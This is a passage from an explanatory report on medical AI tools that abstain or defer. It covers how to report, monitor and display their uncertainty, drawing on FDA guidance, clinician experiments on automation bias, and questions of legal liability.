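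The paper does include a worst-case analysis, with a sensitivity of 80.7%, but for a different group of missing patients. It assumes that the program was wrong about each of the 40 people whom the reading center never finished grading. A buyer who sees "worst case" in a test report should check which missing patients it refers to.

To reach the 96.1%, staff were allowed up to three attempts at the photographs, and could then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and make up to three more. About 24% of participants needed the drops to get a result. A clinic that didn't use them could expect to get no result for roughly a quarter of its patients, which is similar to the rejection rate in the Thai clinics. Coverage figures from two products are hard to compare unless both developers state how many attempts they allowed.

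The trial can't show whether the program was more likely to reject patients who had the disease. Disease was present in 30% of the rejected group and 24% of the others, which the researchers call comparable. But the rejected group had only 33 people, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%.

### Unequal abstention across groups

The trial also compared the 819 people in its main analysis with the 73 it had to leave out. Based on the trial's counts, the analysis left out 29% of people with cloudy or ungradable lenses, compared with 5% of everyone else. It left out 12% of people aged 65 or over, compared with 6% of younger people, and 13% of Black participants, compared with 6% of white participants.

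Abràmoff and colleagues report that lens status differed significantly between the two sets of people but race did not. A direct comparison of Black and white participants shows a gap that chance would produce only about once in 1,000 trials, but this is less convincing because the comparison was chosen after seeing the data. The 73 people also include the 40 without a reading center grade, so the program may not have caused the difference. A breakdown of the 33 rejections alone would have been more useful. Some inequality is legitimate, since a cataract blocks the view of the retina and someone with a cloudy lens may need an eye specialist anyway.

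Abstention can also make a tool less fair to the patients it does answer for. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that letting a model abstain when its confidence is low usually raises average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) explains that this happens when a model relies on spurious correlations, which are patterns that accompany the disease in the training data but aren't reliably connected with it.

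For example, a model might learn to recognize a collapsed lung partly from the drain that doctors insert to treat it. It will then miss, with high confidence, many collapsed lungs in patients who haven't been treated yet. A confidence threshold won't catch those errors, but it may remove many correct answers, because the model was less sure of them. In the invented figures below, the larger group has the pattern the model relies on and the smaller group doesn't.

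| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct when the tool always answers | 810 (90%) | 60 (60%) | 870 (87%) |
| Correct answers set aside | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Wrong answers set aside | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Correct among the remaining answers | 770 of 800 (96%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 800 of 860 (93%) |

With the abstention rule, overall accuracy rises by six points, but in the smaller group accuracy falls from 60% to 50% and 40% of patients get no answer.

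Jones and colleagues found that abstention can work well when a model is equally accurate across groups before it abstains. As a simple early check, developers can measure each group's accuracy with the abstention rule switched off. If the gap between groups is already large, raising the threshold is a poor remedy. The researchers had more success with a training method that focuses on the group where the model does worst. They didn't study the downsides of abstaining or whether different rates of abstention are fair, so their results don't establish how much extra abstention a group should accept in return for fewer errors.

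In its draft guidance, FDA recommends planning an analysis by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment, and by the user's skill where relevant. A developer needs enough patients for a firm conclusion about a group only if it makes a specific claim about that group. That is practical, but a report may then contain a group of 30 people with four rejections, which is compatible with a true rejection rate from about 5% to 30%.

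### What a test report should state

A hospital comparing two tools needs the same figures for both:

- coverage, with the number of attempts allowed and the reasons for each abstention
- accuracy on answered cases, as counts as well as percentages
- worst-case accuracy, counting each abstention as an error
- what happened to patients without an answer, including how many had the disease and how long they waited for a diagnosis
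- all of these by patient group, site and type of equipment

In the 2007 guidance, FDA also recommends reporting how many people the researchers planned to test, how many they tested and how many they left out of the final analysis. Readers could use these numbers to tell whether a developer removed poor images before the test began. Removing those images leaves a quality gate little to reject, so it will abstain far less in the test than in a clinic.

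The report should name the software version, because FDA wants to know about any difference between the version tested and the one on sale. It should also confirm that the developer fixed the abstention threshold before seeing the test data.

Repeat testing is also worthwhile. FDA's draft describes studies that measure the same patient several times, by the same or different operators, and warns that image models can be sensitive to small changes in rotation or lighting. For a tool that abstains, the developer should record how often it accepts one photograph and rejects another taken a minute later. If this happens often, a quick retake will produce an answer in many rejected cases, but a nurse can also keep retaking the photograph until the tool accepts a marginal one.

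Chatbots have no image gate, but testers can adapt the six-cell table to them by including some questions that give enough information to answer and some that don't. Abstaining when there is enough information suggests over-deferral, and answering when there isn't suggests overconfidence.

### Testing the clinician and the tool together

A developer can measure all of this in standalone tests, without clinicians. FDA's draft distinguishes these from reader studies, which compare clinicians' performance with and without the tool. Reader studies are typically the main evidence for software that helps clinicians interpret images, because they measure the benefit to its users.

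A study of a tool that abstains has to include the cases it rejects. Otherwise the results show only how readers perform when the tool gives an answer. The same radiologists could read 300 scans on their own and, some weeks later, read them again with the tool, including 60 that it declines to assess. The researchers would compare accuracy and reading time separately for the 240 answered scans and the 60 declined ones. If readers do worse on the 60 when they see the tool's message than when they work alone, the message itself is causing harm, perhaps by suggesting that the scan isn't worth a careful look. A developer should test how clinicians respond to these messages in its own product before selling it.

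FDA also describes usability tests, which check whether people can find information, understand it and act on it. For more complex devices, it suggests a small clinical study that records how users interpreted the output and what they did next. For example, a developer could show nurses the message "insufficient image quality" and watch whether they retake the photograph, book another appointment or tell the patient that everything looks fine. If the tool ran silently alongside normal care, the developer could measure how often it abstained but not how staff would respond.

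### Tracking abstentions after launch

FDA warns that a device's performance can decline as patients, diseases or incoming data change. Staff may be slow to notice the decline if the process is highly automated, or if a different team sees the patient after the tool makes its prediction. The draft suggests that a monitoring plan cover changes in patients, shifts in the input data, missing or duplicated values, and changes in how people use the device. It also suggests that the plan explain how the manufacturer will issue corrections and tell users about them.

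FDA generally doesn't require such a plan for a 510(k) submission, the route that most AI devices have taken. It has authorized about 1,450 AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Manufacturers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a gradual rise in rejected scans may not look like any of these, so the hospital has to watch for it.

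The requirements may change. FDA has made finalizing the draft guidance one of its top priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Congress has told FDA to assess whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices in use. In September 2025, FDA asked the public how to measure real-world performance, including which metrics and data sources to use and what should trigger reassessment of a device (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

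The abstention rate is one of the easiest things to monitor because nobody has to know the correct diagnosis. A hospital can count abstentions the same day, while confirming a missed cancer may take years. Hospitals should break the rate down by site, scanner and patient group. Suppose a hospital has ten scanners, each handling 100 scans a week, and the tool normally rejects 10%. If one scanner develops a fault and its rate jumps to 30%, the hospital's overall rate rises only to 12%, which could easily be mistaken for normal weekly variation.

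A hospital can use simple statistics to set the level that triggers action. With *n* scans a week and a usual abstention rate of *p*, the standard deviation of the weekly abstention count is the square root of *np*(1 − *p*). For 1,000 scans at 10%, that is about 9.5, so if the rate hasn't changed, the count will almost always fall within three standard deviations of 100, or between about 72 and 128. The faulty scanner raises the hospital's count to 120, which is below the upper limit, so it triggers no action. For a single scanner with 100 scans, the upper limit is 19, and 30 abstentions would exceed it.

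A small clinic has to collect data for longer to detect a modest rise in rejections. If it takes 50 photographs a week and usually has five rejected, it would need 12 rejections in a week to pass the same limit. Combining four weeks of data lowers the limit from 24% of photographs to about 17%, but a problem could then last up to a month before anyone reacts. The hospital should also decide in advance who responds to an alarm, who reads the extra scans and when to switch the tool off.

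Counting abstentions doesn't measure confident errors, so someone also has to audit a sample of cases. For declined cases, the reviewer would check whether a specialist could have read the image, whether the patient had the disease and whether anyone followed up. For answered cases, a random sample is inefficient when errors are rare. In the British chest X-ray study, the software missed something significant in about one of every 400 X-rays it classified as normal. An auditor who reviewed 200 such X-rays would have about a 60% chance of finding no misses. It would help to review more cases close to the threshold and to check later diagnoses in patients the tool had cleared. Checking later diagnoses is better at finding confident errors, which may be far from the threshold.

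A chatbot's owner can rerun a fixed set of questions after each model update, including some that lack an essential fact. The questions should stay private, or they may end up in the next model's training data.

### What registries and recognition programs ask for

Radiology has the most developed guidance on monitoring. In 2026 the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR), a US professional body, approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (ACR, *JACR publishes Assess-AI technical framework for ongoing monitoring of clinical Imaging AI*, 2026). Under the parameter, practices should keep an inventory of their AI tools, test each one locally before using it on patients, and monitor it for safety risks and declining performance.

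The ACR also runs ARCH-AI, a program that recognizes facilities for their use of imaging AI but does not accredit whole hospitals. The steps include defining the clinical need, testing the tool on local data, training radiologists to use and troubleshoot it, and monitoring it afterward, according to Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms*. The local test is the obvious time to measure the abstention rate, because a hospital needs a baseline before it can recognize a change. Many organizations find gaps in their acceptance testing and monitoring only after they start using AI, according to *ARCH-AI and Assess-AI*, an AHRA article for imaging managers.

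The American College of Radiology says its *Assess-AI* registry collects results from participating sites and monitors how often the AI agrees with radiologists' reports, as well as imaging equipment, scanning protocols and software versions. A site can compare its results with national figures and with similar facilities. The registry can also collect patient demographics, which would allow comparisons between groups.

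Comparing hospitals would help explain why a tool abstains. A hospital whose tool rejects 15% of scans can't tell from its own data whether the tool is too strict or the hospital's scanner produces poor images. If the same software version rejects only 5% at similar hospitals, the scanner or the way staff use it becomes the more likely explanation.

Agreement with radiologists is a less complete measure because it exists only for scans that the AI answered. A site joining the registry should ask how the registry records the rest. High agreement may also mean that radiologists are following the software, especially if they see its output before they write their reports. Radiology Business reported in *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined ARCH-AI, but only four systems were fully live in Assess-AI at the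 time, with dozens more preparing to join.

### What a sudden change can mean

The pattern of a change often suggests its cause. Radiology Business lists new scanners, altered imaging protocols and a changing mix of patients as reasons a tool's performance can drift. The table lists other possible causes.

| Change in abstention rate | Possible cause | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rises on one scanner | A fault, a dirty lens or a new protocol | Recent scans from that machine |
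| Rises everywhere on the same day | A software update or a broken data feed | Version history and missing inputs |
| Rises slowly at one site | Older or sicker patients | Whether the patient mix has changed |
| Falls everywhere on the same day | An update that loosened the threshold or fills in missing values | Old images that the tool used to reject |
| Falls at one site | Better photographs, or staff no longer submitting difficult patients | Eligible patients compared with patients submitted |

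A fall in the rejection rate can go unquestioned for months because it reduces everyone's work, while a rise usually attracts attention because someone has to handle the extra cases. The cause of a fall may be harmless, such as better lighting. But some nurses in the Thai clinics edited images to get them past the quality gate, and a manager looking only at the rejection rate would have seen that as an improvement.

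A manufacturer may also have planned the change. Under a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews in advance, a manufacturer can make specified modifications to a device without a new submission. It could use one to adjust the abstention threshold at sites with different scanners or patients. A hospital should ask for notice of any change that affects abstention, along with the expected new rate, so that it can reset its alarm limits and schedule enough people to read the rejected scans.

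## How clinicians respond when a tool shows doubt

An abstention helps a patient only if the clinician responds well to it. Researchers have asked clinicians what they want a tool to show, run experiments on how they use that information and, much less often, checked whether patients fare better. The findings can conflict. A doctor may ask for a confidence score and then ignore it, or use it and become no more accurate.

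### What clinicians say they want

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of whom worked in intensive care or emergency departments. While 79% agreed that understanding a tool's outputs increases their trust, only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Three-quarters would trust AI advice about a stable patient on a ward, compared with 44% for a critically ill patient.

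The 79% is weak evidence that clinicians want tools to show doubt, because someone could agree with that statement and want clearer reasons but no confidence score. The survey's main groups of questions covered the usefulness of AI, trust in different situations and what matters when a hospital introduces a tool, and none of them specifically concerned confidence scores or abstention. Only 39% of respondents had used AI in their clinical work, so most were judging tools they had not yet tried.

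Eleven clinicians also compared pairs of mock alerts in interviews. Ten preferred opt-in alerts, and seven favored recommendations linked to evidence. Each pair differed in several ways at once, so the researchers couldn't tell which difference mattered.

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025), Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried out a model on made-up patient records. The model estimates which of four treatments suits a patient, such as treatment for depression or for panic disorder. It displays each estimate as a violin plot, which is narrow when the model's estimates agree and wide when they are spread out. The psychologists expected this kind of decision to be ambiguous, so the plots supported their trust in the model. But they would rely on it only for low-risk work, such as screening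 patients before an interview, and only with safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk.

Some clinicians in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* wanted a confidence level for each region the software highlighted. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* describes a survey of pathologists who saw which parts of an image had led to a high- or low-confidence prediction. About 70% agreed that this information increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed.

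Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and argue that designers should aim for "appropriate trust", meaning that clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice. A confidence display that made doctors trust every answer a little more would not meet this aim.

Clinicians' stated trust in a tool is also a poor guide to how they use it. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave 121 telehealth providers written cases with photographs of patients' throats. The providers first used the Centor Score, a standard checklist of symptoms, and then a mock AI tool on different cases. They agreed with the AI more often than with the checklist and were more accurate with it, yet they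 said they trusted it less and sent more patients for a confirmatory test in person. Many of those tests were avoidable because the mock tool was always right, but the providers could not have known that.

### When endoscopists disagree with a tool

Some AI tools help endoscopists judge what they see when they examine the gut with a camera. In *Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps*, van der Zander and colleagues (2024) asked 23 endoscopists to decide whether each of 60 bowel polyps was benign or premalignant. They first made a diagnosis alone. They then saw the tool's prediction, either by itself or with a calibrated score from 0 to 100, and gave a final diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 69.3% for the first diagnosis to 76.6% for the final one.

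The endoscopists initially disagreed with the tool 501 times and adopted its prediction in 183 of those cases (36.5%). Adding the score made them less likely to adopt the prediction, except when the score was above 60. They also used the predictions less when consulting the tool was required than when it was optional.

The scale may explain part of the result. A score of 0 meant a benign polyp and 100 a premalignant one, so scores around 50 were the least certain. A score of 5 indicated a benign polyp with high confidence, but a busy endoscopist could easily read it as low confidence. The endoscopists may also have been reluctant to call a polyp benign because missing a premalignant one is the worse error.

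In 244 of the 501 disagreements (48.7%), the endoscopists either adopted a correct prediction or rejected a wrong one. The researchers concluded that appropriate trust was common. But only two diagnoses were possible, so the final answer was right in slightly fewer than half of the disagreements, about as often as random guessing would be.

A second experiment used videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the esophagus that can lead to cancer. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) reports how 22 endoscopists assessed 96 videos with and without a tool that highlights suspicious tissue. In 16% of decisions, the endoscopist gave a wrong answer even though the tool was right.

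The detailed results show that about 4% of the diagnoses that were correct without the tool became incorrect with it (31 of 710), whereas the abstract reports 9%. The 9% matches a different measure: of the 122 decisions the endoscopists changed, 11 abandoned a correct answer that the tool supported. In the other 20 cases, they abandoned a correct answer because the tool was wrong.

The published counts allow a comparison of the two experiments. The polyp figures are estimates that assume every endoscopist diagnosed all 60 polyps and changed a diagnosis only after a disagreement.

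| | Polyps | Barrett's esophagus |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists without the tool | 69% correct | 69% correct |
| Endoscopists with the tool | 77% correct | 74% correct |
| Tool alone | about 85% correct | 85% correct |
| Endoscopist wrong, tool right: switched to the right answer | about 40% (142 of 358) | 36% (86 of 240) |
| Endoscopist right, tool wrong: switched to the wrong answer | about 29% (41 of 143) | 29% (20 of 70) |

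The last two rows are close, so endoscopists who disagreed with the tool were only slightly more likely to switch to its answer when it was right than when it was wrong. A useful display of doubt would widen that gap. Persuading doctors to follow the tool more often would have raised accuracy in both experiments, but only because these tools were more accurate than the doctors. In a clinical study of polyps described by Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, however, experienced endoscopists were right 75.2% of the time and the tool 71.6%. When the two agreed, accuracy was 78.1%, so agreement was only modestly reassuring.

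The Barrett's tool had an accidental signal of doubt, because its highlighting stayed steady on some lesions and came and went on others. When endoscopists changed a wrong answer to a right one, the highlight had lasted more than three seconds in 82% of cases, compared with 38% when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Giving less weight to unsteady highlights might therefore have helped an endoscopist avoid some mistakes. Roser and colleagues didn't test a confidence score, but they suggest that future studies should.

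In later interviews, endoscopists often couldn't explain why they had disregarded the tool, beyond a sense that its answer "did not feel right". A number alone might not overcome that feeling. Timing may matter too, since a doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis has to change her mind to accept conflicting advice. One study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that doctors and AI together did better when the AI's recommendation came first. For suspicious scans, the German mammography program in PRAIM showed the AI's result only after the radiologist's own reading, to keep that reading independent. A hospital has to choose between the risk that doctors will reject good advice and the risk that seeing the advice first will sway their judgment. The right order may depend on whether its doctors or its tool make more mistakes.

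### When a wrong answer carries no warning

Mammography provides the clearest measurement of automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

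| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the tool's suggestion was wrong. The size of the drop in accuracy might differ in a real clinic, because the researchers had built up trust in the product and then made 30% of its suggestions wrong. They also compared right and wrong suggestions rather than different displays of confidence, so the experiment shows how much harm a good warning could prevent but didn't test whether doctors would heed one.

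AI can also raise a doctor's confidence without prompting another look at the image. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* recorded why radiology residents changed their assessments after seeing an AI suspicion level. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. Their reasons for changing the rating itself varied, and sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had missed.

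*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a similar problem. Clinicians using a decision support tool diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when its suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident when the tool was on, but their confidence didn't track whether the tool was right. The developers now plan to show the model's certainty next to each label.

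Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, used an invented disease to test whether 105 physicians would learn a tool's weak points by using it. An AI supposedly labeled each of 60 fictitious patients as highly or weakly sensitive to a treatment. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with treatment and 20% without it. The physicians saw the result after every decision.

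The physicians still treated 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the treatment's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. Because they treated fewer patients in the second group, they also saw fewer recoveries there, which made the label look more accurate. In a second experiment, the treatment had no effect, and the physicians did not notice.

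Doctors in practice know far more about their patients than these physicians did, but the feedback they get is slower and messier, and often comes from a colleague who saw the patient later. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only one followed decisions over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance with the AI. A hospital shouldn't assume that staff will learn on their own when to doubt a tool.

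### Two experiments on stated certainty

Only two of those 45 studies examined the effect of showing clinicians how certain the AI was. One of them, *SPICED-ACS* (Knoery, Bond and colleagues, 2019), covered software that reads electrocardiograms for signs of a major heart attack. According to Jackson and colleagues, showing the software's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the software displayed high certainty. The reviewers describe the worse performance as a possible sign of automation bias.

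Automation bias lowers accuracy only when the advice is wrong, so if it was the cause here, the software must sometimes have shown high certainty in a wrong answer. Suppose software shows 95% certainty on each of 100 tracings but gets only 70 right, and a cardiologist working alone would get 80 right. If she follows every answer, she gets ten fewer right than she would alone. If the software were well calibrated and got 95 right, she would get 15 more. If automation bias was the cause, a developer should fix the score before the display, and should check calibration before showing clinicians a number.

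The other experiment involved 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Every piece of advice came with a confidence score between 65% and 94%. As an explanation of the advice, some physicians saw boxes around the important parts of the X-ray, and others saw a typical example of the suggested disease for comparison.

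When the advice was right, the boxes led to more accurate diagnoses than the examples did, but only when the score was below 80% for radiologists and 80% or higher for the other physicians. This may be because radiologists could use the boxes to check a doubtful finding themselves, while the others needed a confident answer before they found the boxes useful.

Jackson and colleagues summarize this as experts benefiting from explanations of low-certainty advice while non-experts did not. The finding is narrower, because every physician saw some kind of explanation and the experiment compared two kinds. Every physician also saw a score, so the results can't show whether a score is better than none. The scores were random, so a physician who sensibly paid more attention to a 92% than to a 67% gained nothing by it. The boxes were also more precise at high confidence, so the score was not the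 only difference between high- and low-confidence advice.

Physicians' accuracy in that experiment depended far more on whether the advice was correct than on the score. They were right in about 85% to 93% of cases when the advice was correct and about 24% to 26% when it was incorrect.

Two studies are weak evidence for any rule about expertise or certainty. The count is low partly because the reviewers required at least 30 participants, which led them to drop 222 papers at the last stage of selection. The polyp, Barrett's and mammography experiments would all have been too small to include. The cutoff makes sense for comparing types of doctor, but it excludes small experiments in which each doctor makes many decisions.

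Another result suggests that doctors may not react at all when a tool displays a low confidence number. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians rated their trust in each AI diagnosis of a skin lesion. Their trust averaged 6.95 for high-confidence diagnoses and 6.96 for low-confidence ones. It varied much more with agreement, averaging 7.55 when the clinicians shared the AI's diagnosis and 4.8 when they didn't. These ratings measured trust rather than accuracy.

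### Whether to show the tool's guess

A tool that defers usually has a best guess, and the developer has to decide whether to show it. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this choice with wildlife photographs instead of medical images. They asked 198 people recruited online whether an animal was present in each of 80 pictures from automatic cameras, all of which the AI had deferred on. Each person saw 20 pictures with each of four messages.

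| | AI's guess hidden | AI's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% correct | about 56% correct |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% correct | about 59% correct |

The right-hand figures are calculated from averages in the paper. People did best when they were told that the AI had deferred but weren't shown its guess. The researchers suspect that the notice led people to expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder, but they didn't measure how long anyone looked.

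The guess did harm because people and the AI tended to do badly on the same pictures. When the AI was right, most people were already right, so its guess raised their accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points. When it was wrong, people were unsure and easy to mislead, and its guess lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. People were also more likely to follow the AI when they had little confidence in their own answer.

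The researchers chose the pictures so that the AI's guess was right half the time, no better than chance. In an earlier test, it was right on 58% of all the images it deferred. A hospital tool might be right on 70% of its deferred cases, and hiding its guesses would then withhold useful information. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks or for experts. They also tested two people who worked with the wildlife photographs. The deferral notice helped both, though the effect of the guess differed slightly.

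None of this research involved clinicians or patients, so it can't settle how a radiology program should behave. But it supports the earlier concern that a deferral message may change how radiologists read scans, an effect the CoDoC simulations couldn't capture. A developer could test this by repeating the four-way comparison with radiologists and a few hundred deferred scans.

### Comparing the formats

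Take the blurred CT scan of the woman with the new knee. A program could present its doubt in several ways.

| Format | What the doctor might see | Evidence from people using it |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Clot: 55%" | Several small experiments with mixed results |
| Category | "Deferred to radiologist" | Helped online volunteers, untested with clinicians in that experiment |
| Plain words | "A clot is possible" | Very little from clinicians |
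| Reason for doubt | "Movement has blurred the lower lungs" | Mostly indirect, from explanations of answers |
| Silence | No result and no message | Did worse than a deferral notice among volunteers |

Percentages give the most detail, but the evidence doesn't support showing one by default. Showing certainty improved heart attack diagnosis overall, reduced use of the polyp tool at most scores, and didn't change trust in the melanoma tool. If a developer shows a number, it should be calibrated and its meaning obvious. "Benign, 95% certain" is harder to misread than a score of 5 on a scale where 100 means premalignant, though the two formats still need to be compared in a study.

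**Categories** are simpler, and Bondi and colleagues suggest that people without a background in statistics may find them easier to interpret. But they lose detail. In the earlier cost example, the tool deferred everyone with a risk between 1% and 80%, so one label would cover patients with very different risks. The hospital could use the hidden score to decide which deferred scans a radiologist reads first. Categories can also mislead as much as numbers, as the meaningless labels did in the treatment experiment.

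Expressing doubt in plain words has had the least testing with clinicians. Jackson and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians agreed with AI more when it gave an instruction than when it neutrally described the situation. This suggests that when a tool abstains, "repeat the scan" may get a better response than "image quality is low". It also makes a wrong instruction more dangerous, because clinicians are more likely to agree with it. Vague words such as "possible" leave each reader to guess a probability. In the survey of chatbot users, a tentative tone made little difference to patients.

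**Reasons for doubt** are attractive because staff can see from them what to do next. But most research on explanations has studied reasons for an answer. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 13 studies that measured how well clinicians performed with such explanations. The explanations improved performance in five studies, had no effect in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong.

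A reason for abstaining carries less of that risk because it doesn't support a particular diagnosis. The closest evidence comes from ConfiDx, which helped specialists explain gaps in a record. The reason also has to be correct, since a wrong one could lead a nurse to pursue the wrong test. Software can reliably report that a creatinine result is missing, because it can check the record, but ConfiDx struggled to explain which evidence a diagnosis lacked.

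Silence can mean hiding the tool's guess or hiding the fact that it abstained. The wildlife experiment gives some support for hiding the guess but none for hiding the abstention. PRAIM's program put no label on scans it wasn't confident about, and cancer detection rose, but the radiologists knew to read unlabeled scans as usual. On a ward, a visible notice would help keep staff from mistaking a missing sepsis score for a low one. A pop-up for every abstention would add to alert fatigue, so a line where the score normally appears is probably enough.

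For most tools, a sensible starting point is a short notice that gives the status, a reason the software can verify, and the next step, such as "Not assessed: scan blurred by movement. Radiologist to read now." This format combines findings from different experiments, and no study described here has tested the whole message. The Barrett's and polyp results also suggest testing it separately on cases where the tool would have been right and cases where it would have been wrong, because an average can hide opposite effects.

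### Whether patients do better

Almost all of this evidence comes from surveys and simulations. Only two of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI. The review covered only research published by May 2025, and only three of its studies used large language models. Doctors may respond differently to a chatbot they can question about an uncertain answer.

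Trials of complete AI tools have had mixed results. Jackson and colleagues cite two deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations they disagreed with, and patients' outcomes didn't change. One was a randomized trial of a model meant to guide blood clot prevention in hospitalized children. Even an excellent model can't help many patients if doctors reject its advice whenever they disagree with it.

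The evidence for AI is stronger in colonoscopy. Baydili and colleagues describe a trial in 12 English hospitals in which AI raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma (a polyp that can become cancer) from 48.4% to 56.6%. But evidence that such tools prevent cancers or deaths remains limited, and larger trials don't always confirm promising early results. In a trial of 29,514 people at 24 hospitals, AI did not significantly increase detection of stomach tumors, although it reduced the areas that endoscopists missed.

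None of these trials isolated the effect of showing doubt. To do that, a hospital would need to keep the same tool and vary only the notice, for example by randomly assigning deferred scans to one of two versions and counting delayed or missed diagnoses. If the current notice led to a delay for 2% of deferred patients and a better one for 1%, the trial would need roughly 2,300 patients per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The hospital in the earlier staffing example, with 120 deferred scans a day, would have enough patients for both versions in about six weeks. The final diagnoses would take longer, but a large hospital could readily run the trial.

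### Explaining a tool's doubt to patients

Patients may also want to know what it means when a program couldn't assess their scan, but there is even less research on this. Baydili and colleagues found that researchers in gastroenterology rarely evaluate how well AI explanations help doctors communicate with patients.

*Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* (Gökmen and Demir Gökmen, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 120 people awaiting surgery at a Turkish hospital. Half of them spent five to seven minutes with a nurse who explained that AI may support health professionals but doesn't replace them, that the care team remains responsible, and that information from AI can be general or uncertain. The other half spent the same time discussing routine preparation for surgery with a nurse.

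Anxiety before surgery was 2.56 points lower in the first group after adjustment for initial anxiety (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 2.87). The researchers had judged a two-point difference to be meaningful. Patients in that group also felt more in control and reported less uncertainty about AI.

The result is encouraging but probably exaggerated. Patients and nurses knew which conversation they were having, and patients filled in the questionnaires immediately afterward. Anxiety fell by at least two points in 48 of the 60 people who heard about AI and in only one of the 60 others, a gap so large that the researchers warn about the effects of novelty and of wanting to please. The trial supports telling patients who is responsible, but no AI tool was used in their care, so it can't show how they would react to news that a program had failed to read their own scan.

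The researchers point out that simply calling AI safe may encourage too much trust, while stressing its uncertainty without context may cause alarm. A doctor could avoid both by telling the woman with the new knee, "The computer couldn't check your scan because the pictures were blurred. That doesn't tell us whether you have a clot. A radiologist is looking at it now, and I'll come back with the result within the hour."

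## Who is liable when a tool declines or should have

Suppose a radiologist finds the clot in the knee patient's lung two days late, and the patient sues for the harm caused by the delay. She could claim negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone else. A doctor's standard of care is what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the same situation. She could also claim that a product was defective, meaning that its design or manufacture made it less safe than the law requires. A lawsuit for failure to warn would claim that the maker did not tell users about a danger it knew about or should have known about. Under any of these theories, she also has to show that the failure or defect caused her injury.

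Courts have had little chance to apply these ideas to clinical AI. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, used invented cases because there were too few real ones. That may change soon. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites the radiologist Leonard Berlin's data on the first lawsuits over new imaging technologies in Cook County, Illinois. They came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT and four years after MRI.

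### The tool is wrong and the doctor follows it

If the imaging program clears a readable scan that contains a clot, and the radiologist agrees, the patient could sue the radiologist for negligence. The law here is fairly settled. Doctors are responsible for their own readings, and the program's agreement is only one piece of evidence about whether the radiologist was careful. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence too, and the patient could separately accuse the hospital of choosing or testing the program carelessly.

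A claim against the maker is less certain. The patient might argue that the design was defective because the program should have abstained. Many US states require her to show that a safer design was feasible, and an obvious candidate is a program that abstains more often. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, abstaining on 200 cut the missed clots from 15 to 3.

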